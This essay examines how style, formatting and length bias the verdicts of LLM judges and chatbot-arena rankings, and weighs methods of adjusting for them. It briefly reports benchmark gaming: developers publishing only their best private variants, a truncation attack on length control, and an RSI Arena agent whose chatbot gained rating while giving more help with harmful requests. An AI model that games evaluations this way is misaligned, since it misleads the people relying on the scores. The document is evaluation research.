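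| Judge | Style score | Length score | Markdown chosen in 30 pairs also judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |

Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred markdown but leaned towards shorter answers, so a correction for length alone would miss its main bias. It chose markdown every time on mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference on creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Each of these figures comes from only ten questions. Headings and lists may make a mathematical answer easier to follow, in which case preferring them isn't a mistake.

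To find out whether people share the preference for markdown, the study's author and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. *Judging the Judges* concludes that those four are biased relative to human readers.

The human evidence is weak because the two people agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, and one of them knew what the study was testing. The 95% confidence interval for their average extends to about 70%, just below Llama's 73%. But Llama called about a quarter of the pairs ties, which the two people never did. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown about 96% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, which matches the human rate.

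Reformatting can also change content. Turning a paragraph into a list may drop the "because" that connected two points, and a new heading may state a conclusion that the prose only implied. A program that only removes bold type avoids this, since every word stays the same. Removing list markers is riskier, because the items may run together and become hard to read.

### Padding and trimming

The padded answers in *Judging the Judges* averaged 178 words, compared with 64 for the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was supposed to expand the originals without adding facts, but in 16 of the 50 pairs its version was shorter. Because the study scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer, a vote for the longer answer in those pairs was a vote for the original, which makes the length scores harder to interpret.

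To make its trimmed pairs, the study cut 25 answers at the end of a sentence, reducing their average length from 485 words to 182. These pairs test whether a judge detects missing content, not whether it prefers longer answers.

Padding an answer can easily add information by accident. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates wordiness with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The short one says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy one also mentions jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and refers to the stress hormone cortisol. A reader could reasonably prefer the wordy one because it says how much exercise to do.

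Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini lengthen or shorten answers by adding or removing filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences. They then used a classifier to reject versions whose meaning had changed. It rejected well under 1% of about 474,000 pairs, so either the edits rarely changed the meaning or the classifier was lenient.

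They tested a reward model with these edits, and counted a verdict as length-biased if more than half of the edited versions reversed it. This happened for 47% of 49,861 pairs. But they had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, where length was most likely to have decided the verdict, so the figure would probably be lower for a random sample of preference data.

Another approach is to pad an answer that is known to be worse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted an error in one answer of each pair, then doubled the flawed answer's length with harmless material. A judge passed only if it chose the correct answer both before and after the padding. Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most of the benchmark's tests, but on a harder subset their scores for resisting padding differed by as much as 74 points. That subset included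 only items that at least one judge had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often padding matters.

The same paper explains why researchers can't edit old arena answers and keep the original votes. Differences in style between the two models' answers influenced those votes. People might vote differently on the edited answers, so researchers have to collect new votes.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A language model asked to rewrite an answer often makes changes nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever its instructions. If a researcher compares the scores of an original and its rewrite, the difference includes the effect of these unrequested changes.

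They demonstrated this with a feature that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, and scored the reviews with a reward model. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. This comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

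GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the right answer, an effect of zero. For a long answer y, the same method estimates the effect of length as

$$R(\text{lengthen}(\text{shorten}(y))) - R(\text{shorten}(y))$$

where R is the reward model's score. For an originally short answer, the rewriter lengthens first and then shortens. Averaging over many answers gives the overall effect, and the score of the original text is never used. Across the film reviews, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

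The method gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions and those changes affect the score equally whether or not the answer has the feature under study. Correcting typos fits both conditions well. Length is harder, because shortening an answer tends to remove facts and lengthening it tends to add them. These changes don't cancel, so the estimate would count the value of an added fact as an effect of length.

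Some evidence suggests that rewrites are worse when they remove a feature than when they add one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated ordinary rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one. A more guided procedure narrowed the gap, with ratings of 9.60 and 9.32. Lower quality in one direction is a reason to check the rewrites for lost or added content, though it doesn't prove that an estimate is biased.

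Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models and found that length had much smaller effects than it appeared to have in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They propose that much of the models' apparent length bias comes from other differences between the answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to compare reward models and LLM judges with people. For each feature, they created pairs of answers to 100 questions and collected three human votes on each pair. The models preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time and wordier answers 60.1% of the time. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, so people must have liked the lists too. This conflicts with the near-even split between the two annotators in *Judging the Judges*. LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, so there is a stronger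 case for correcting their preference for length than for lists.

### Information mass

A researcher can also ask a model to write at a given length from the start, as in Han's Korean experiment and AlpacaEval's concise and verbose instructions. The prompts and the model stay fixed, but the content can change along with the length, so these experiments measure the effect of asking for a longer answer, not of extra words alone.

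Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They divide an answer's quality Q into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Here z is the answer and x is the prompt. D is desirability, the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable, which depends on properties such as correctness and consistency but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured by entropy, which rises as a text becomes more varied but not when it repeats itself.

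One study compared altered GPT-4 answers with ordinary ones, using GPT-4 as the judge. Repeating an answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of unrelated details did far worse than ordinary answers with similar entropy. By contrast, concise answers won 16% of the time and detailed ones 66%. This judge evidently didn't reward length for its own sake. Tripling an answer is unusually obvious padding, though, and subtler filler might still raise the win rate.

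They also had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's 805 prompts at five assigned lengths, and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Words requested | Average words written | Entropy per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

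The win rate rose with entropy until the longest answers, which had the most information but won less often than those of 600 to 800 words. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example by being less consistent. This is plausible, but they don't measure desirability separately, so any drop in the win rate that entropy doesn't predict can be attributed to lower desirability afterwards. This makes the theory hard to refute. Entropy also can't distinguish useful facts from irrelevant ones.

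Extra information is often a good reason to vote for a longer answer. If a traveller asks about a museum, a 150-word answer might describe the collection, while a 300-word answer might also warn that the museum closes on Mondays. Adjusting for length in such cases is over-adjustment, because it removes some of the credit the longer answer gets for the useful warning.

### Matching answers by length

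Hu and colleagues used the five sets of GPT-4 answers to build a benchmark called AdapAlpaca, which compares each tested answer with the GPT-4 answer from the same length band. This controls for length without a regression, although answers within a band can still differ in length. In the 200 to 400 word band, for example, a 210-word answer can be compared with one of 390 words.

AdapAlpaca doesn't randomize anything, and the content of its reference answers can affect the comparison. GPT-4 has to pad a 900-word answer to a simple question and leave something out when it answers a complicated one in under 200 words. A tested model may therefore win because the reference answer was an unnatural length. The paper acknowledges that forcing an answer to a particular length can change its quality.

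Twenty-five people who work in technology also compared the answers. The table shows how often three kinds of GPT-4 answer won. GPT-4 wrote the "enhanced" answers when told to be detailed, relevant and logical. The last column gives AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

| GPT-4's answers | People, ordinary reference | People, matched reference | LLM judge, matched reference | LLM judge, length-controlled |
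|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

With matched references, the judge's win rates were within about one point of the human win rates. Length-controlled win rates are meant to predict the result when answers are equally long, so they should also be compared with the human win rates on matched answers, where the gaps are 2 to 10 points. Hu and colleagues instead compare them with human votes that used the ordinary reference, where the answers differed in length. They take the resulting gaps of up to 24 points as a sign that length control is unreliable. Length control is still less accurate than matching in this test, but it performs much better than their comparison suggests.

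Matching also gives a rough idea of how much of an improvement comes from length. The researchers tested Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training lengthened the largest model's answers from an average of 184 words to 267 and raised its win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points, so most of the improvement remained for both models when the references were similar in length to their answers.

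These gains are not strictly comparable, because the opponent changes as a model's answers get longer. A model whose answers grow past 200 words faces a stronger opponent, since GPT-4's answers of 200 to 400 words won 47% of comparisons with its ordinary answers, while those under 200 words won only 21%. AdapAlpaca has the same weakness as indirect standardization, because it evaluates each model on its own mix of lengths.

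### Testing a regression with minimal pairs

Experiments can also show whether a regression on existing data gets the right answer. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked language models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities. For each type of item, they showed 200 pairs in both orders, with 50 wordings of the question, which gave 20,000 choices. They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how features such as size, spelling and popularity affected the choices.

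Many of the features were correlated. Larger numbers tend to have larger digit sums, for example, so a preference for one can look like a preference for the other. To separate the features, the researchers created minimal pairs, which differ in one feature and are as similar as possible in the rest. The numbers 602 and 512 would make such a pair, since both are even and have three different digits that add up to 8, but 602 is larger.

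The regression, fitted only to the original choices, predicted the win rates in these experiments well. For numbers, the correlation between predicted and experimental win rates was 0.94, with an average error of 5.1 percentage points. For names, the correlation was 0.88 and the average error 7.8 points.

In the original choices, multiples of 10 won between 37% and 52% of the time, depending on the language model, which suggests indifference or dislike. In the experiment, being a multiple of 10 raised the win rate by 31 to 35 percentage points from a baseline of 50%. The results probably differ because a final zero lowers a number's digit sum, and the models tended to prefer larger sums. Only an analysis that accounts for both features can reveal the preference for round numbers.

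This is good evidence for using regression when the features are simple and the analyst has measured nearly everything that affects the choice. A program can calculate a number's size, digit sum and divisors exactly, and a number has few other properties that could affect a choice. Names have associations that spelling and popularity don't fully capture, which may be why the predictions for names were less accurate.

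Prose answers are much harder. An arena regression omits their correctness and usefulness, which affect both their length and the vote. True minimal pairs are also difficult to make, because changing one sentence can alter the meaning of the next. Blumer and colleagues chose short items partly because interactions between words make it hard to tell why a model prefers one long text to another. They also studied the choices of language models, not human votes.

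Even for numbers, the predictions may not be precise enough for a close ranking. An error of five percentage points near 50% equals about 35 points on the arena scale, almost twice the estimated effect of one standard deviation more bold type in the full French regression (18 points).

An arena could run a similar test on its own style coefficients by removing bold type from a random selection of answers before users see them. If the French estimate is causal, one standard deviation more bold type should raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 52.6%. If the experiment found 51.5%, the arena could fix the coefficient at that lower value and estimate the models' strengths again, subtracting about 10 points instead of 18. Distinguishing between these two values would take roughly 65,000 votes, less than half the number in the French study.

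## Whether adjusted rankings track quality better

Open-ended answers have no official grades, so researchers cannot check an adjusted ranking directly against the true quality of the answers. They instead check whether the ranking agrees with other preference rankings, matches results on tests with right answers, resists manipulation, or looks plausible to people who know the models. An adjustment can do well on one check and badly on another.

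### Agreement with other preference rankings

The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 in AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena is evidence of the first kind. Zilinskas and colleagues made a similar comparison between Compar:IA and LMArena's ranking of 16 July 2026, using the 49 models they could match. Compar:IA's raw scores had a correlation of 0.792 with LMArena's unadjusted ranking. The correlation was 0.800 after adjustment for formatting alone and 0.710 after adjustment for formatting, length and language. Adjusting for formatting alone also raised the correlation with LMArena's style-controlled ranking, from 0.768 to 0.808. Neither rise is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the fall to 0.710 is.

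Two arenas can agree because their voters share tastes, good or bad. Adjusting both for style can also make their rankings more alike, whether or not style was biasing the votes. If two restaurant guides stop scoring the view, their rankings may converge even if diners are right to care about it.

### Agreement with tests that have right answers

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the French rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests. The others cover science, mathematics, programming and reasoning. The table shows the rank correlations.

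| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw | Formatting control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

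Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every 95% confidence interval for the change includes zero. For the Epoch index, the interval runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so the adjustment could have made agreement slightly worse or slightly better. The seven declines are also weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the comparisons use the same arena rankings and overlapping sets of models.

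The comparison with the Epoch index leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved dozens of places when Compar:IA's live site turned on style control. It therefore can't show whether those moves were improvements.

*RSI Arena* provides a second comparison. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors voted between the chatbots. Style control narrowed the range of the chatbots' ratings from 365 points to 208 but hardly changed the ratings' correlation with progress on 12 benchmarks, which was 0.73 before the adjustment and 0.72 after.

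Benchmarks are an imperfect standard for judging whether adjusted rankings track quality. The chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth of ten in the style-controlled ranking. It reasoned at great length, and in 8.6% of its arena answers it reached its word limit before giving a conclusion, so the site had to prompt it for one. Voters had good reason to mark it down for this long reasoning, even though it helped in mathematics.

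### Evidence that judges overlook errors

These results seem to conflict with evidence that judges reward style over correctness. In 2024, *Style Outweighs Substance* examined LLM judges on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Each judge gave an overall preference and separate verdicts on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between a model's overall score and its style score was 0.999, compared with 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

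"Style" here means the judge's opinion of the writing, not a count of headings. A judge that liked an answer may also have rated it highly on everything else, so the 0.999 doesn't prove that style determined the verdict.

A second experiment altered the answers of the highest-scoring model. Adding one important factual error to each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the answers sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Compressing them lowered it by 63%, although the instructions were to keep every factual claim. An answer could therefore contain a serious mistake and keep most of its score. The percentages don't give the judge's exact priorities, because one error is a smaller change than a new tone in every sentence.

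The paper also introduced SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. For one model, extra training on preferences raised its Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8. Its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, while its instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points and its safety score by 5.0. The large gain in the judge's score therefore came with small, mixed changes on tests with right answers.

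The judges in those experiments are now old, but related problems persist. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes recent work in which judges failed to react to edits that should have mattered, and judges of citations accepted claims that the cited passage didn't support.

Length can also distort tests of judges. In RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, the better answer is never longer than the worse one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that length is still a clue, because a judge can compare the two lengths. A judge that preferred shorter answers could do well. The paper recommends showing every pair at three deliberately chosen levels of style.

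### Why both findings can hold

A judge can have a real bias towards style even if removing that bias makes its rankings agree less with capability tests. Suppose a model's arena score is the sum of its substance, its style and everything else that affects votes. Each part varies by the same amount across models, and the third is unrelated to the other two. If r is the correlation between style and substance across models, then

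$$\text{correlation of raw score with substance} = \frac{1 + r}{\sqrt{3 + 2r}}$$

A perfect adjustment removes the style part of the score and leaves a correlation with substance of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If style and substance are uncorrelated, the raw score's correlation with substance is only 0.58, so the adjustment helps. If the correlation between style and substance, r, is 0.5, the raw score's correlation with substance is 0.75, and the same adjustment makes the ranking a worse guide to substance. The raw and adjusted rankings are equally good when r is about 0.37.

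Voters in this example reward style as much as substance, which is a large bias if style is worthless to them. But better models also use more of the style voters like, so the bias happens to push scores in the right direction. Adjusting for style removes this bias but doesn't make voters better at noticing errors.

The benchmark comparisons can therefore show which ranking better predicts benchmark results, but they can't settle whether style misleads voters. So far, they give no reason to prefer the adjusted ranking for predicting those results.

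### Patterns within the French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjustment lowered the correlation between how much a model formats and its rating from 0.60 to 0.46. Because the ratings and the adjustment come from the same votes, they can't show whether the remaining correlation exists because better models format more or because the regression didn't fully adjust for voters' preference for formatting.

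They also divided models into three tiers by raw rating. One standard deviation more bold type was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning in the bottom tier, 12.2% in the middle and 13.5% in the top. This could mean that formatting makes weak answers look better than they are. But it could also mean that weak models use more bold type in full answers than in refusals and failures. And because the tiers were based on votes, they already partly reflected how much voters liked each model's formatting.

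A third check used the 7,273 battles in which raw and formatting-controlled scores predicted different winners. The winning answer had more bold type, lists and headers in 51.6% of these battles, and the losing answer had more in 40.9%, so heavier formatting was again associated with winning. Testing whether the winners deserved their votes would require grading the content, or changing the formatting while keeping the content fixed, as in the rewriting experiments.

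### Plausibility and manipulation

Style control moved GPT-5.3 to first place on Compar:IA's live site, which looks right to anyone who expected it to lead. Zilinskas and colleagues call this kind of plausibility face validity. Other results look worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed fourth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also stayed ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, despite a lower Epoch index (140 versus 155). Choosing only favorable examples can make either ranking look better.

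Experts' impressions can also come from the surface features the adjustment is supposed to remove. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language model output often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong.

Resistance to manipulation is a more practical test, but the result depends on the attack. AlpacaEval's length control made it harder to raise most models' scores by asking for longer answers, but it also made the truncation attack possible. Style control does little against developers who privately test many versions and publish only the best. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues documented this practice on Chatbot Arena. If ten equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average by chance, and adjusting for length doesn't correct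 that error.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

An arena regression has no measure of correctness, so its style coefficients may be wrong. A sensitivity analysis calculates how much an unmeasured cause could change the result. One common measure is the E-value, which Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, give for a risk ratio RR above 1:

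$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

In their example, people with low incomes were 1.27 times as likely to die during the study as other people, after adjustment. The E-value is 1.86, which means a hidden cause could explain the whole association if it had a risk ratio of 1.86 with both low income and death, after adjustment for the variables already in the analysis. Researchers then have to judge whether such a cause is likely.

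The full French regression associates one standard deviation more bold type with 11% higher odds of winning. Because winning is common, the E-value formula uses the square root of this odds ratio, about 1.05, which gives an E-value of 1.29. A confounder could easily be that strong. In the earlier examples, strong answers win 70% of the time and weak ones 30%. At those rates, bold type could have no effect and the association would still appear if 56.5% of the answers with more bold type were strong, compared with 50% of the others.

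Another measure, the robustness value, uses shares of variation instead of risk ratios. It was 7.6% in a related analysis of the income data, so to remove the association, a hidden cause would have to explain at least 7.6% of the remaining variation in both income and death. Inoue and colleagues also compare hidden causes with known ones, and found that even a cause three times as strong as sex would not remove the association. An arena could compare hidden causes with length in the same way, though correctness may matter much more to voters than length does.

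There is also an E-value for mediation, which measures how strong a hidden cause shared by the mediator and the outcome would have to be to explain away the mediated effect. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities* used it to study how much of the link between education and health is explained by work and habits. A hidden cause would have needed risk ratios of about 1.92 for women and 3.06 for men to explain away that part. In an arena, the corresponding hidden cause is the substance of the responses. None of these measures shows whether the hidden cause exists or corrects the estimate for it.

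### Negative controls

A negative control tests for bias by checking for a relationship that should not exist. Suppose people who take a vitamin have fewer heart attacks. If they also have fewer car accidents, which the vitamin can't prevent, they are probably more careful people in general.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control. The control must have no causal link with the exposure or outcome it is paired with, and it must be subject to the same bias as the relationship under study. Researchers can't test the second condition, and in a review of 184 papers cited in the article, only 4.3% explained why the bias should be the same.

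An arena could create a negative control by having each model answer the same prompt a second time and hiding that answer from voters. The analyst would add the amount of bold type in the hidden answers to the regression, alongside the style of the answers voters saw. Voters can't react to formatting they never saw, so if it still predicts their votes, a likely reason is that models use more bold type on the kinds of prompt they handle well.

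Finding no association would be less informative. The answer that voters saw could contain an error that the unseen answer doesn't, so the two don't share every source of bias. *Negative controls*, another guide to the method, warns that opposing biases can cancel each other and that an association can arise from a different bias than the one under study. Bots and colleagues therefore advise deciding in advance what will count as no association.

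### Hidden biases shared by several judges

Averaging several LLM judges reduces their individual errors but not the ones they share. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from shared biases without any human grades. Their method starts from the pattern of agreement between judges, which they write as

$$\Theta = S - L$$

Here Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, shows which judges are related once the others are taken into account. S contains direct links between a few judges, and L contains the influence of hidden factors on many judges. CARE-SVD, the simpler version of the method, assumes that the strongest factor in L is quality and the others are confounders, and it weights the judges accordingly.

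On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the smallest error of the five methods tested, up to 26.8% below that of majority voting. On Chatbot Arena preferences its accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 55.1% for simple averaging. But it did worse than averaging on three other preference datasets, including one where it scored 54.3% and averaging scored 63.4%. A second version, CARE-Tensor, which uses patterns among three groups of judges, beat averaging on all six classification and preference datasets.

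CARE-SVD assumes that the strongest factor the judges share is quality, which is risky when judges also respond to style. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five judges clearly preferred markdown. If such a preference is the judges' strongest shared influence, CARE-SVD could treat formatting as quality and remove real quality as a confounder. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a concern. The theory behind CARE-SVD also assumes that the hidden factors are independent, which is doubtful when better answers tend to be longer.

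Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, rely on trusted grades from the start. They grade a small sample of answers, learn to predict those grades from the judge's scores, and can include answer length in the prediction. They then check each model separately to see whether the average prediction error is zero:

$$E[Y - f(S, X)] = 0$$

Y is the trusted grade, S is the judge's score, X is the other information, and f is the prediction. In a test on 4,961 Arena prompts with five versions of a chatbot, grading 5% of the answers was enough to put 99% of pairs in the right order. The check also flagged a deliberately unhelpful version whose predicted grades were 0.31 too high.

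GPT-5 supplied the trusted grades in this test, so a bias in GPT-5 would have gone unnoticed. An arena could run a similar test with careful expert grades. If the adjusted scores consistently underrated models that format heavily, relative to those grades, the adjustment would be removing too much.

### What developers optimise

Publishing an adjusted score changes developers' incentives. Suppose one standard deviation more bold type actually raises a model's rating by 10 points, but the regression subtracts 18. A developer can then gain 8 points by removing that much bold type, even where it helps readers. If the regression subtracts only 5, adding bold type still gains the model 5 points. Developers can also add features that the regression leaves out, such as tables.

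*RSI Arena* gives some indirect evidence about whether style control removes the incentive to write longer answers. After the first round of voting, each AI agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. The instructions didn't mention length, but five of the ten chatbots then wrote longer answers. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. This strategy worked despite style control, perhaps because the original answers had been too short to be useful. Another chatbot kept its answers at about the same length and still gained 98 points.

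Across the ten chatbots, changes in rating were unrelated to changes in benchmark results. One chatbot's style-controlled rating rose by 68 points while its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points and it gave more help with harmful requests. The agents worked from individual votes, so the experiment doesn't show how developers would respond to an adjusted leaderboard.

The incentives can also shift when a site re-estimates its coefficients. Between the two rounds of *RSI Arena*, the length coefficient rose from 0.169 to 0.394 and the bold-type coefficient fell from 0.223 to −0.007. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain the changes. Even so, a developer who had removed bold type to suit the first round's adjustment would have gained nothing in the second.

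### How to report an adjusted ranking

A publisher should state the estimand next to the score, such as "win rate as written" or "win rate if both answers had the same length and number of headers, lists and bold phrases", rather than use an unclear label like "debiased score". The publisher should also say who voted and on which prompts, since voters in a French arena and a panel of clinicians may value different things.

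Readers need the raw and adjusted scores together. Inoue and colleagues note that researchers who can't tell whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator are sometimes advised to report results with and without adjusting for it. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend showing both rankings and saying what the adjustment may remove besides bias. In their data, Mistral Small 2603 ranks ninth before adjustment for formatting and 33rd after.

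Sites should also report overlap beside each adjusted score. A site could publish each model's typical answer length and the share of its battles in which the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, the cut-off Ayyagari used. If that share is close to zero, the adjusted score is mostly an extrapolation, and the site should label it as one.

Finally, the publisher should choose several sets of features before seeing the results and show the ranking adjusted for each. Length alone, formatting alone, and both together would be a reasonable minimum. In LMSYS's first analysis, for example, Claude 3 Opus ranged from 16th to 8th depending on the adjustment. Readers learn more from that range than from any single rank, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for it.
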